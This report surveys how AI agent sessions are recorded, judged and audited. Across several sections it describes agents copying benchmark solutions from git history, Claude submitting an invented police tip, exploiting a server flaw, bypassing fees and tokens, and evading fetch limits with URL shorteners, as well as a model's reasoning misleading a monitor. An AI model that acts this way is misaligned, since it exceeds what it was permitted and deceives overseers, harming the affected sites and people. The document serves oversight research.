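| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

In most of the violations, the agent found the official solution in the software's git history. The rate fell sharply in the newest models, which may be less inclined to look for the solution. The history may also have been harder to reach in their test runs, since the researchers used existing runs and didn't equalise access. They don't attribute the fall to better alignment. On another coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 had a slightly higher rate than Fable 5 (3.0% compared with 1.5%), a difference of about one task.

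The fall also may not carry over to on-screen work. Restricting access to the git history removes one source of answers but doesn't stop an agent from drawing a screenshot. Rerunning WeaveBench with the newest models would be a better test.

Removing a shortcut can reveal how much an agent depended on it. In one task, three models were supposed to reconstruct a robot's joints from its geometry, and all three found a published description of the robot online. Luo and colleagues then blocked network access and gave each model three new attempts. Only Claude Fable 5 succeeded, and only once, by working out the joints from the shapes of the parts. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had used a shortcut on 12 of those 13.

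## How reliably a judge can reconstruct conduct from a trace

People can't practically read thousands of sessions with hundreds of steps each, so several of these audits relied on a judge, usually a language model that reads the trace and gives a verdict. If the judge misreads the trace, the audit is wrong even when the recording is complete. WeaveBench only spot-checked its judge's verdicts. Researchers measure how often judges err by comparing their verdicts with those of people who have read the same sessions.

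### Judges in 2025

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison for web agents. It covers 1,302 sessions from agents running on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six experts reviewed each session's screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. A second expert labelled some of the sessions and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time.

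The main measure was precision, the share of accepted sessions that succeeded. The best of the 12 judges, GPT-4o reading the final page's accessibility tree, scored 69.8%, so about three in ten of the sessions it accepted were failures.

The judges were much worse at recognising side effects. The same GPT-4o judge flagged 92% of the sessions that had them, but only 7.7% of its warnings were correct, or about twelve false alarms for every correct one. The other judges' precision on side effects ranged from about 7% to 14%. Repetition was easier to recognise, with precision around 80% or higher, presumably because a loop is visible in the list of actions. To recognise a side effect, a judge has to know which actions the user would have wanted.

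Judges made some mistakes because they believed the agent's own account. In one session, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and a judge without screenshots agreed. More evidence didn't always help. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot and 62.1% when it also had the accessibility tree.

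The benchmarks' own checking scripts had a precision of 83.8% but detected only 55.9% of the real successes. One script rejected a correct full-sentence answer about a national park because it was written to match only the park's name. Judges were attractive despite their errors because they could accept answers that a script's author hadn't anticipated.

### How the Universal Verifier reads a session

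These models are now old, and later judges also read traces more methodically. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such judge, Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which was released in April 2026.

The judge first writes a list of criteria from the user's request alone, before reading the trace. In early versions, a single model call wrote the criteria and scored them, and the model tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done. The criteria must also cover only what the user requested. When a user wanted a music event and songs by its performers, an earlier version added criteria for ticket prices and links, which the user hadn't asked for, and failed the session with 5 points out of 9. Without those criteria, the same session scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

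The verifier then rates each of the $T+1$ screenshots for its relevance to each of the $N$ criteria, giving $(T+1) \times N$ ratings, and keeps the few highest-rated screenshots for each criterion. It can therefore keep a screenshot from the middle of a long session if that screenshot is the best evidence on one criterion. The whole procedure takes many model calls; a typical session with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65.

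Next, the verifier scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's actions and text and then with the selected screenshots. Differences between the scores point to claims that the screenshots don't support. When the agent's account conflicts with the screenshots, the verifier relies on the screenshots. In one case, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page the agent had opened showed 2.8%.

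The result has two parts. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task, given the obstacles it met. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of criteria that apply to the session, $e_i$ the points earned on criterion $i$ and $m_i$ the maximum. Then

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} e_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} m_i}$$

A criterion is left out of both sums if its condition never arises. For example, reporting the price of a window seat doesn't count if no suitable flight exists. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it can't pass may get full marks for process and still get 0 for outcome.

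Before it gives the outcome score, the verifier checks the session separately for side effects, because criteria written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do. One user wanted to compare the shipping costs of a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. An agent that causes a side effect like this almost always fails on outcome, and it also loses process points depending on how serious the side effect is.

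In the hotel search, the verifier would probably notice that no screenshot supports the word "refundable". Rosset and colleagues treat this kind of omission as a failure, as in their example of an agent that named the top hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions. The email address would be harder to catch, because the side-effect pass looks for material consequences such as an unrequested enrolment, which a screenshot of the filled-in form wouldn't show.

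### What three judges read

The usual points of comparison are two older judges, the WebVoyager benchmark's own judge and WebJudge. WebVoyager's judge puts every screenshot into one request, which can overload the model. Partly for that reason, *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) introduced WebJudge, which extracts key points from the task and selects the most relevant screenshots.

| Judge | Screenshots | Action history | Final answer |
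|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | all, or the last 30 by default if there are too many | no | yes |
| WebJudge | those most relevant to the task | yes | no |
| Universal Verifier | those most relevant to each criterion | yes | yes |

These choices limit what each judge can find. WebVoyager's judge doesn't receive the list of clicks, so it would have to infer from the screenshots that the hotel agent had unticked "refundable". In a long session, it could also lose the early screenshots that show the pop-up. WebJudge leaves out the final answer so that a false claim of success can't influence its verdict. This also prevents it from checking the answer against the evidence, and the hotel agent's only error in front of the user was a claim in its answer.

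None of the three receives a network log, so none could tell whether the email address left the browser.

### How often they are wrong

Rosset and colleagues tested the judges on CUAVerifierBench, a set of sessions that people labelled for process and outcome. Microsoft's experts labelled 140 sessions. Annotators working for Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents, labelled another 106, with at least two people labelling each session. All the sessions came from Fara-7B, a small browser agent.

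The false positive rate is the share of failed sessions that a judge accepts as successes. The table gives this rate for outcomes, along with the share of real successes that each judge rejected.

| Judge and its model | Microsoft's labels: failures accepted | Microsoft's labels: successes rejected | Browserbase's labels: failures accepted | Browserbase's labels: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
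| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

In their original form, WebVoyager's judge accepted at least 45% of failed sessions as successful and WebJudge at least 22%, compared with 1% to 8% for the Universal Verifier. Part of this difference comes from the newer model, since both older judges accepted far fewer failures when run with GPT-5.2. But they also rejected many more real successes, so the verifier's design seems to help too.

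The 1% figure probably makes the verifier look better than it is, because Rosset and colleagues repeatedly tested new versions on those 140 sessions while building it. The 8% figure is a better guide to how it performs on new sessions. The verifier is also strict, rejecting nearly a third of the sessions that people considered successful.

A judge's results in one evaluation may not carry over to other agents and tasks. WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks in its original evaluation, but on only 67% of Microsoft's sessions and 48% of Browserbase's.

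Raw agreement can also mislead, because two people who mark almost everything as a failure will agree often by chance. Rosset and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the Browserbase sessions, the verifier's kappa with the human outcome labels was 0.58, while the annotators' kappa with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

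That conclusion needs qualifying because the annotators gave the labels behind the 0.58 after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. The verifier's kappa with their earlier, independent labels was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. After reading the verifier's reasons, the annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure.

Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but it did catch mistakes. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions because the agent had set all the right filters. The verifier's output identified a cheaper car visible in the results. The annotator wrote that plausible background knowledge had sometimes filled gaps in the evidence. A reader might make the same mistake with the hotel agent's "refundable". A verifier's reasons can improve a human review, but the independent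 labels are a fairer test of the verifier.

People also found conduct harder to judge than results. Inter-annotator kappa for process was only 0.36 to 0.45, depending on the measure and on whether annotators had seen the verifier's output. Labels with this much disagreement can't establish that a judge is very accurate about conduct.

Human labels can also be wrong. A Microsoft expert reviewed 30 sessions that *AgentRewardBench* had labelled as successes and considered eight of them failures.

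The choice of judge can change a benchmark's results considerably. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded on 90.6% of WebVoyager tasks according to the benchmark's own judge, but on 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. The true figure may well lie in between, since WebVoyager's judge is too lenient and the Universal Verifier is too strict.

### From error rates to wrong acceptances

A judge's false positive rate is the share of failed sessions that it accepts, so it doesn't directly give the share of accepted sessions that failed. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 sessions, 300 succeed, and a judge accepts 90% of the successes, or 270. With a false positive rate of 22%, it also accepts 154 of the 700 failures, so 36% of its 424 acceptances are wrong. With a rate of 5%, it accepts only 35 failures, so about 11% of its 305 acceptances are wrong.

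In general, let $p$ be the share of sessions that succeed, $r$ the share of successes the judge accepts and $f$ its false positive rate. Then

$$\text{share of acceptances that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

The 90% in this example is generous. On the Browserbase sessions, the Universal Verifier accepted 69% of the successes and 8% of the failures. At those rates, it would accept 207 successes and 56 failures out of the 1,000 sessions, so about 21% of its acceptances would be wrong.

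The same judge has much higher precision when the agent succeeds more often. If 900 of the 1,000 sessions succeed, a judge that accepts 90% of successes and 22% of failures accepts 832 sessions, of which only 22, or less than 3%, are failures. Precision figures from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. The formula also helps explain the poor results on side effects in 2025, because side effects were so rare that even a modest rate of false alarms would have produced more false warnings than real ones.

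Papers don't all calculate these rates the same way. *StructAgent* (2026) used a WebJudge-style judge with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, which agreed with human labels on 86% of 150 sessions. The paper reports 4.7% false positives, which is seven of all 150 sessions. The rate used here is a share of failed sessions only, so it would be about 9% if half the sessions had failed.

### Separating observations from claims

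A judge also has to decide which parts of a trace to believe. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's stated reasoning can mislead judges. *VeriCUA*, an October 2026 system from Google and the University of Hong Kong, deals with this by dividing evidence into two classes.

Attested evidence is an observation of the computer's state, such as a file, a database row or a screenshot taken after the action. Asserted evidence records what the agent intended or claimed. It includes the agent's reasoning, its message that the task is complete, and a screenshot from before the action. VeriCUA also counts the action log as asserted evidence, because the log records requests and not their effects. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but not to establish that the agent met a requirement.

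VeriCUA inspects the computer or the recording before it writes its requirements, whereas the Universal Verifier writes its criteria without seeing the trace. Inspecting first helps VeriCUA find out, for example, where a note-taking app stores its notes. It could also lead VeriCUA to shape the requirements around what it finds, so each mandatory requirement must follow from the user's instruction.

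Each requirement then gets one of three verdicts:

- **Met**, if attested evidence supports it.
- **Unmet**, if separate checks contradict it.
- **Unknown**, if the evidence doesn't settle it.

VeriCUA counts a task as a success only if every mandatory requirement is met, and as a failure if any is unmet. If none is unmet but some are unknown, it gives no verdict when working on a live computer.

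On 361 OSWorld sessions, a simple judge accepted 27.9% of the failures and 75.0% of the successes, while VeriCUA accepted 13.9% of the failures and 71.3% of the successes. VeriCUA decided 78% of the cases and was right in 88.7% of those. But the comparison favours VeriCUA because the simple judge saw only the final screenshot, while VeriCUA could open files on the machine after the agent had finished. The researchers also counted every undecided case as a rejection, which can't add false positives but can reject real successes.

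However, the 13.9% may overstate VeriCUA's errors. In about 18 of the 28 sessions it represents, OSWorld's official script appears to have wrongly marked a success as a failure. Some of the simple judge's apparent errors may have the same cause.

A test on Android phones isolates the effect of giving a judge more access. VeriCUA reached a verdict in 45% of cases when it could inspect only the screen, and in 82% when it could also read files and stored data. It wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failures under both conditions. In one session, an agent was supposed to record one video but recorded three. Two other judges accepted the result, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

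### When the recording holds no evidence

Someone reviewing a session afterwards usually has only the recording. VeriCUA searches the recording forwards for evidence that the agent met each requirement and backwards for evidence that it didn't. It runs up to three such searches and counts a requirement as met only if every completed search finds attested support for it.

This judge agreed with the reference labels more often than three other judges did on all five sets of recordings. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 1.4 percentage points on WebArena, a set of web tasks, to 4.7 points on a set of especially difficult sessions, where it agreed with the labels 70.4% of the time.

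But VeriCUA's advantage over a single model call is small on ordinary sessions. On the full set from which the difficult sessions came, VeriCUA scored 87.2%, while one call to the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 87.0%. A single call to Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.7%. The Gemini call scored only 57.0% on the difficult sessions, so VeriCUA's extra work seems to help mainly with those.

A verifier can't check every requirement from a recording. Suppose the last screenshot shows an edited document. On a live computer, the verifier could open the file to see whether the agent saved it, but it can't do that with a recording. Marking the requirement as failed would blame the agent for a gap in the trace, and marking it as met would mean taking the agent's word. If the verifier marks it "unknown", a reviewer at least knows which fact to look for in another record.

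Many users need a yes or no for every session. When a recording leaves requirements unknown, VeriCUA falls back on a quick judgment it made before its detailed search, as it did for 23% of the WebArena sessions. It still marks the requirements as unknown, so a reader can distinguish a supported verdict from a guess.

How often VeriCUA has to guess depends on what the trace contains. With screenshots alone, it could settle 33% of the WebArena sessions from the evidence. Adding accessibility trees raised that to 75%, while its accuracy stayed at 80.0%. With the trees alone, it could settle 85%, but its accuracy fell to 76.7%.

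Accessibility trees can reveal mistakes that a screenshot doesn't show. In one session, the final screenshot showed shoes within the user's price limit. The tree showed that the agent was on a search page instead of the requested category page and that some shoes further down were over the limit.

For the hotel search, VeriCUA would require attested evidence that the $180 room was refundable, and the agent's answer wouldn't count. If the trace held only screenshots, the requirement would probably stay unknown, but a DOM snapshot taken while the filter was on might settle it. VeriCUA wouldn't check the email address, because its instructions for recordings limit the requirements to the end state and exclude the method. An auditor could apply the same evidence rules to conduct, but would have to write requirements such as "the agent did not enter personal details".

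*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) examines 100 sessions in which an assistant handled requests such as checking a user's subscriptions. It scores 411 criteria about process separately from 2,175 about outcome, because the two kinds need different evidence.

### Long sessions and unrequested actions

*AgentHorizon*, published the same month, tests whether judges notice a small but important departure from the instruction. Its sessions are recordings of people rather than agents. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in one important requirement and recorded themselves carrying out both. Swapping the instructions within a pair produces sessions in which someone competently does the wrong task. The benchmark has 523 matching instruction-recording pairs and 850 mismatched ones.

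The main results cover 528 difficult cases and use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good sessions the judge accepts and the share of bad sessions it rejects. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

| Judge | Good sessions accepted | Bad sessions rejected | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy on easier cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
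| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |

The difficult cases are ones that three other models often got wrong, so these scores understate how well judges would do on a typical session. Newer models may also do better. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted about a quarter of the bad sessions, and GPT-5.5 accepted a tenth.

In one 195-step recording, the person published changelog text (notes on what has changed in a product) that the instruction hadn't requested. Claude Opus 4.7 had access to the entire recording and judged it a success. It also accepted a session that included an unrequested post to a company's all-staff channel, while GPT-5.5 rejected that session. Both posts are durable effects that a judge could see in the trace, and the difficulty was recognising that nobody had asked for them.

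Judges identified side effects less often than any other type of failure. GPT-5.5 correctly labeled 24.1% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 12.1%, although both correctly labeled more than three quarters of main-task failures. A judge scored only if it rejected the session and chose the right label, so these aren't detection rates. It may have rejected other sessions with side effects for a different reason.

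Judges may miss unrequested actions partly because they open few of the screenshots in a long trace. A typical recording has more than a hundred, but GPT-5.5 opened an average of only 12 and Claude Opus 4.7 an average of eight. A judge that looks for evidence of each requested item may skip the screenshot of an unrequested one. The Universal Verifier's separate side-effect pass is meant to catch what such a judge misses.

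Giving the judge all the screenshots at once doesn't reliably help either. GPT-5.5's score fell to 68.6% when it received them in a single request at reduced size. Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, scored 77.6% that way, compared with 70.4% when it chose what to open.

Judges also sometimes object to harmless differences. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected one valid recording because a copy of some code seemed to be in the wrong folder. The benchmark omits many failures that are common in real agents, such as loops and crashes. The researchers also didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed on the labels.

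With only the instruction and the final screenshot, the judges' balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than chance. With the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, it was 57.7%. When Qwen 3.6 27B received the full recordings without the instructions, it called 98.9% of them successful, since every recording shows someone competently finishing a task. A trace without the user's request is therefore of little use for deciding whether the agent did what it was supposed to do.

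## How long traces are kept and what later reviews found in them

People often have no reason to review a session until weeks later, when a strange charge or a complaint arrives, and by then the trace may have been deleted. The deletion date can therefore matter as much as the quality of the recording. It usually depends on a setting made before the session starts, which many operators presumably leave at the default.

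### What three services store

| | Copilot Studio | Cloudflare's browser recordings | OpenAI's agent interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | yes | no | yes |
| Main contents | screenshots, and actions with coordinates and times | page changes, mouse and keyboard events, navigation | model inputs and outputs, tool calls and results |
| Deletion | after 7 days, adjustable | 30 days after the session ends | no period given in the tracing guide |
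| Export | from the details of each run | through an API | through an API, if the organisation has enabled it |

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building business agents, a reviewer can step through the screenshots of a run and see the instruction, the websites and applications the agent opened, and the credentials it used. Microsoft keeps these detailed logs for 7 days unless an administrator changes the period. The longest fixed period is 33,554,432 minutes, or almost 64 years, and entering 0 keeps the logs forever.

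Administrators can also leave out the screenshots. This removes much of the private material, but the log then records clicks only as coordinates. In the hotel search, a reader could identify just three of the twelve steps from such a log, though Copilot Studio's list of visited websites would help a little.

Neither setting affects the agent's transcript, a separate record that contains basic logs, the model's reasoning messages and a screenshot for each action. A company that turns off screenshots for privacy reasons still has them in its transcripts, and a company whose detailed logs have expired may still find the basic ones there. Administrators can also send audit logs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, through a separate setting that the other two don't affect.

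Cloudflare deletes its recordings automatically, but a developer can download one first and replay it years later. The download requires the session's ID, which the developer's program should save before it closes the browser. The recorder doesn't cover Quick Actions, Cloudflare's alternative to a full browser session.

In OpenAI's interface for developers, a "session" is a whole conversation with an agent and may include several requests. A "trace" covers one cycle of work within it. In OpenAI's example, a cycle lasted 97 seconds, and the main agent handed work to two helpers. The helpers used about half of the tokens and made four of the ten tool calls, so a reviewer who opened only the main agent's steps would miss that work.

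OpenAI's guide gives no retention period, so a developer who might need a trace later should save a copy. That copy can easily be incomplete, because the interface splits long exports into pages and the first page may contain only the beginning of the session. The interface also builds each trace after the cycle ends, so an early export can lack the most recent work.

These terms cover products for developers and businesses, not consumer browser agents, even those made by the same company. Someone using a consumer agent needs to find out whether the app shows past actions or only past answers, whether deleting a conversation also deletes its screenshots, and how long the company keeps its own copy of the session.

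### The case for deleting traces early

When a user asks an agent to find the date of a dental appointment in their mailbox, the screenshots will show the inbox, including senders' names and subject lines. If the agent opens two wrong messages first, the trace will also contain their text. The senders never used the agent and don't know the trace exists, so they can't ask anyone to delete it. A trace may also contain passwords, since some recorders, such as Cua's, keep typed text in full.

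Almost nobody will read most traces, but any stored copy can leak, and an employee with access can browse it out of curiosity. Deleting traces prevents both without relying on people to behave well. It also frees space in Copilot Studio, where detailed logs use up database, log and file storage. Keeping logs for a week is probably enough for their most common use, finding out why yesterday's run failed.

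Masking protects people sooner than deletion does, but it is just as permanent, and developers have to choose what to mask before they know what a reviewer will need.

### The case for keeping them longer

People notice a failed run at once, but not an improper run that produces the right answer. In the hotel search, the first marketing email might arrive a month after the session. By then the user wouldn't know which site had the address, or that an agent had typed it. Regular reviews miss any session whose trace expires before the next review. An organisation that reviews its agents once a month and deletes traces after 7 days can review only about a quarter of its sessions.

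A long record can also clear an agent of blame. If a customer claims that a company's agent cancelled an order without permission, the trace may be the only evidence that the agent asked first.

The owners of the websites that agents visit also have an interest in these records, even if the user would prefer to have them deleted. Someone who runs a small booking site may need to know why a hundred reservations appeared overnight, and the site's own logs won't contain the instruction the agent received.

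### Ways to keep part of the record

One compromise is to keep different parts of a trace for different periods. Screenshots are usually the most revealing part and take up the most space, so an organisation could delete them after a week and keep the action log for a year. This works much better if the log identifies the target of each action instead of recording only coordinates.

An organisation could also run an automatic check as each session ends, keep the flagged sessions and delete the rest. That would quickly remove most of the private data, but it would also delete the evidence of any problem the check missed. Judges often miss side effects, and the check would not cover kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought of yet.

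For typed text, the recorder could store a fingerprint in place of the text itself. Let $v$ be the typed value, $K$ a secret key and $H$ a function that turns the two into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. The recorder stores

$$h = H(K, v)$$

and discards $v$. If the user later suspects that the agent typed their personal email address, a reviewer with the key can compute the code for that address and compare. The reviewer can confirm a suspicion this way but can't read the log to see what else the agent typed. The method is unsuitable for short passwords, because anyone who obtained the key could try every possibility. It also works only for exact matches, so one extra space would hide the address.

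Another approach is to keep the full trace and restrict who can read it. OpenAI requires a key with a specific permission before a program can export traces. Outside reviewers can also read records that a company wouldn't publish. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an initial eight-week agreement that gives METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide-ranging access to transcripts and employees so it can investigate several incidents. Access restrictions don't make a trace less harmful if it is stolen.

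How long traces should be kept depends on what the agent can do. A week seems reasonable for an agent that only reorganises files on its user's computer, but looks too short for one that can send messages, submit forms or spend money, at least for the action log and the instruction, because the people it affects may not notice the effects for months.

### A false police tip found after 72 days

At 11:27 on the evening of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The message began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed that the writer had seen someone matching the description near the scene. The model had invented this. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the main dates:

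| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police also issued a statement on October 9, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

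The record of this session would have disappeared on July 25 with a 7-day retention period and on August 17 with a 30-day period, so Anthropic would have had nothing to find on September 28.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had their own record of the tip but were unaware of the incident until Anthropic contacted them. They then found the submission in the website's tip records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so the police presumably had no earlier way to distinguish it from any other junk message.

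Both records were needed to establish what happened. Anthropic's transcript showed that a model wrote the tip during a test, and the police records showed that no investigator had received it. Even a complete transcript could not have shown the second fact, because it doesn't record what happens inside the other organisation's systems.

The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. An audit that checked the session only against those rules might well have passed it, since a reviewer would have to decide whether a false tip counts as "destructive". The rules in ST-WebAgentBench have the same limitation, because a checker can only count violations of rules that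 someone has already thought of.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the incident among cases that had "minimal real-world impact". But the police said the city took it very seriously and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Both assessments are reasonable. As far as police records show, no detective spent time on the tip, but that was because the website's spam filter caught it, and officials haven't explained why it did. Anthropic had no safeguard that stopped the tip, and a more convincing tip might have reached an investigator. Of the 81 days of delay, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and nine more passed before it told the police. Anthropic could have shortened the delay a little by reporting the tip faster, but much more by reading the transcript earlier.

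### The other cases in the October report

The police tip is an example of one of the report's four categories, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. In the other three, Claude:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token (a code that grants access) or a fee;
- used URL shortening services to avoid limits in its fetch tool, the program that retrieves web pages for it.

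Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each of them and briefed the White House. The company withheld most of the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

These cases would be hard to notice from results. A table of figures from a paid database looks the same whether the agent paid the fee or avoided it. URL shorteners could mislead even someone who has the action log. A shortener replaces a web address with a brief one that redirects to it. If the log contains only the short address the agent requested, and not the redirect or the page's contents, a reviewer who searched it for the name of a restricted site would find nothing.

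Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the report to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That fits the cases involving the token, the fee and the fetch tool, but it fits the police tip less well, because nothing in the published account suggests that Claude had met an obstacle. The tip looks more like a failure to consider who would read the form.

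*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Anthropic found the cases by reviewing transcripts. The review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations where the model should have had no internet access. Anthropic then added other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately allow access. It first searched for incidents as severe as those it had already published and found none. It then looked for less serious cases in which a model had affected real websites in unintended ways.

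The review was unfinished in October. Anthropic was still scanning a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, its internal use of Claude, and the training environments that have internet access.

Rijo points out that Anthropic investigated its own products, and that the report gives no count of incidents or transcripts reviewed and no share of runs affected. The report is therefore good evidence that Claude sometimes does these things but can't show how often. The police tip is better supported than most of the other cases because the police confirmed it from their own records.

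Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It says the tools blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging but weak evidence about future cases, because Anthropic already knew about these cases when it ran the test.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

The largest search Anthropic has described came a month earlier, in its report of September 9, 2026. It followed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models to attack a practice target, and a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. These conditions were unusual, so the incidents are a poor guide to how ordinary browser agents behave. The search is still informative because anyone checking a large store of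 traces faces the same problems.

The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic believed could have involved internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation. It found three of the four incidents, and Anthropic disclosed those three on July 30. To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access.

Staff noticed the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A scan of that set revealed the fourth incident, which dated from January, so the record had been kept for about seven months before anyone knew it was important. The incident had been missed because the earlier scan left out these stored transcripts, not because anyone had misread them.

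Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the first scan. They came from its security testing team, many other kinds of evaluation, training environments and the logs of helper agents, among other sources. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
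2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Having a model read this many traces in full would be very expensive, so a two-stage design is the obvious choice. But any session that the first stage fails to flag never reaches the second. This could be a serious problem for agents that work through the screen. If the trace consists of screenshots and coordinates, the web address may appear only in an image, where a text search can't find it. Someone searching such traces would need to extract the text from the images first, or to have kept a network log.

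The second stage, by contrast, could raise far more false alarms than real ones, because real incidents are so rare. The four incidents comprised seven runs. If the reviewing model wrongly flagged only one transcript in a thousand, it would produce about 9,200 false alarms. Checking them at ten minutes each would take a person more than 1,500 hours, and ten minutes is optimistic because the runs in these incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

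Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small test of the search. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still have about a 24% chance of catching all four. The four also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they are probably more like each other than like any incidents the search missed.

### What rereading changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly wrote in the transcripts that the systems it was attacking were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic now regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

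Some of the new evidence came from restarting the model at chosen points in the stored transcripts, sometimes after editing what it had seen, and observing whether it behaved differently. This requires the model's input up to that point, including its instructions and the results of earlier actions, so screenshots alone wouldn't be enough. With a computer-use agent, the experiment would be much harder if the harness had discarded all but the last few images.

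The agent's written reasoning can also mislead automated reviewers. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the session. They would have caught two of the three incidents disclosed in July. They would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because that model maintained that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no one was being harmed. VeriCUA's rule that an agent's reasoning can't count as proof addresses this kind of error.

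Until the summer of 2026, few people or programs read these transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is fine for common faults but poor for rare ones. If reviewers sample a share $q$ of all sessions and a fault occurs in $k$ of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about

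$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If reviewers sample one session in ten, a fault that occurs once has a 10% chance of appearing in the sample, and a fault that occurs in four sessions has a 34% chance of appearing at least once. The police tip was submitted only once, so a reviewer could easily have sampled thousands of harmless sessions from the same test without seeing it.

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of agents. It also built a classifier that watches for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a later review, a live monitor can prevent harm, and it depends much less on how long anyone keeps the trace. But it can stop only the kinds of conduct its designers anticipated, so people still need the stored trace to investigate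 new questions later.

### Recorded, kept and searched for

Four things have to go right before a review finds an incident. A recorder has to capture it, someone has to keep the recording, the search has to include it, and the reader has to recognise it. The chance of finding an incident is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{recorded}) \cdot P(\text{kept} \mid \text{recorded}) \cdot P(\text{searched} \mid \text{kept}) \cdot P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{searched})$$

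If each of the four factors is 90%, the review finds only about 66% of incidents. Better judges improve only the last factor. The third factor was the problem in Anthropic's first scan, and the second may well be the problem for an organisation that deletes traces after a week.

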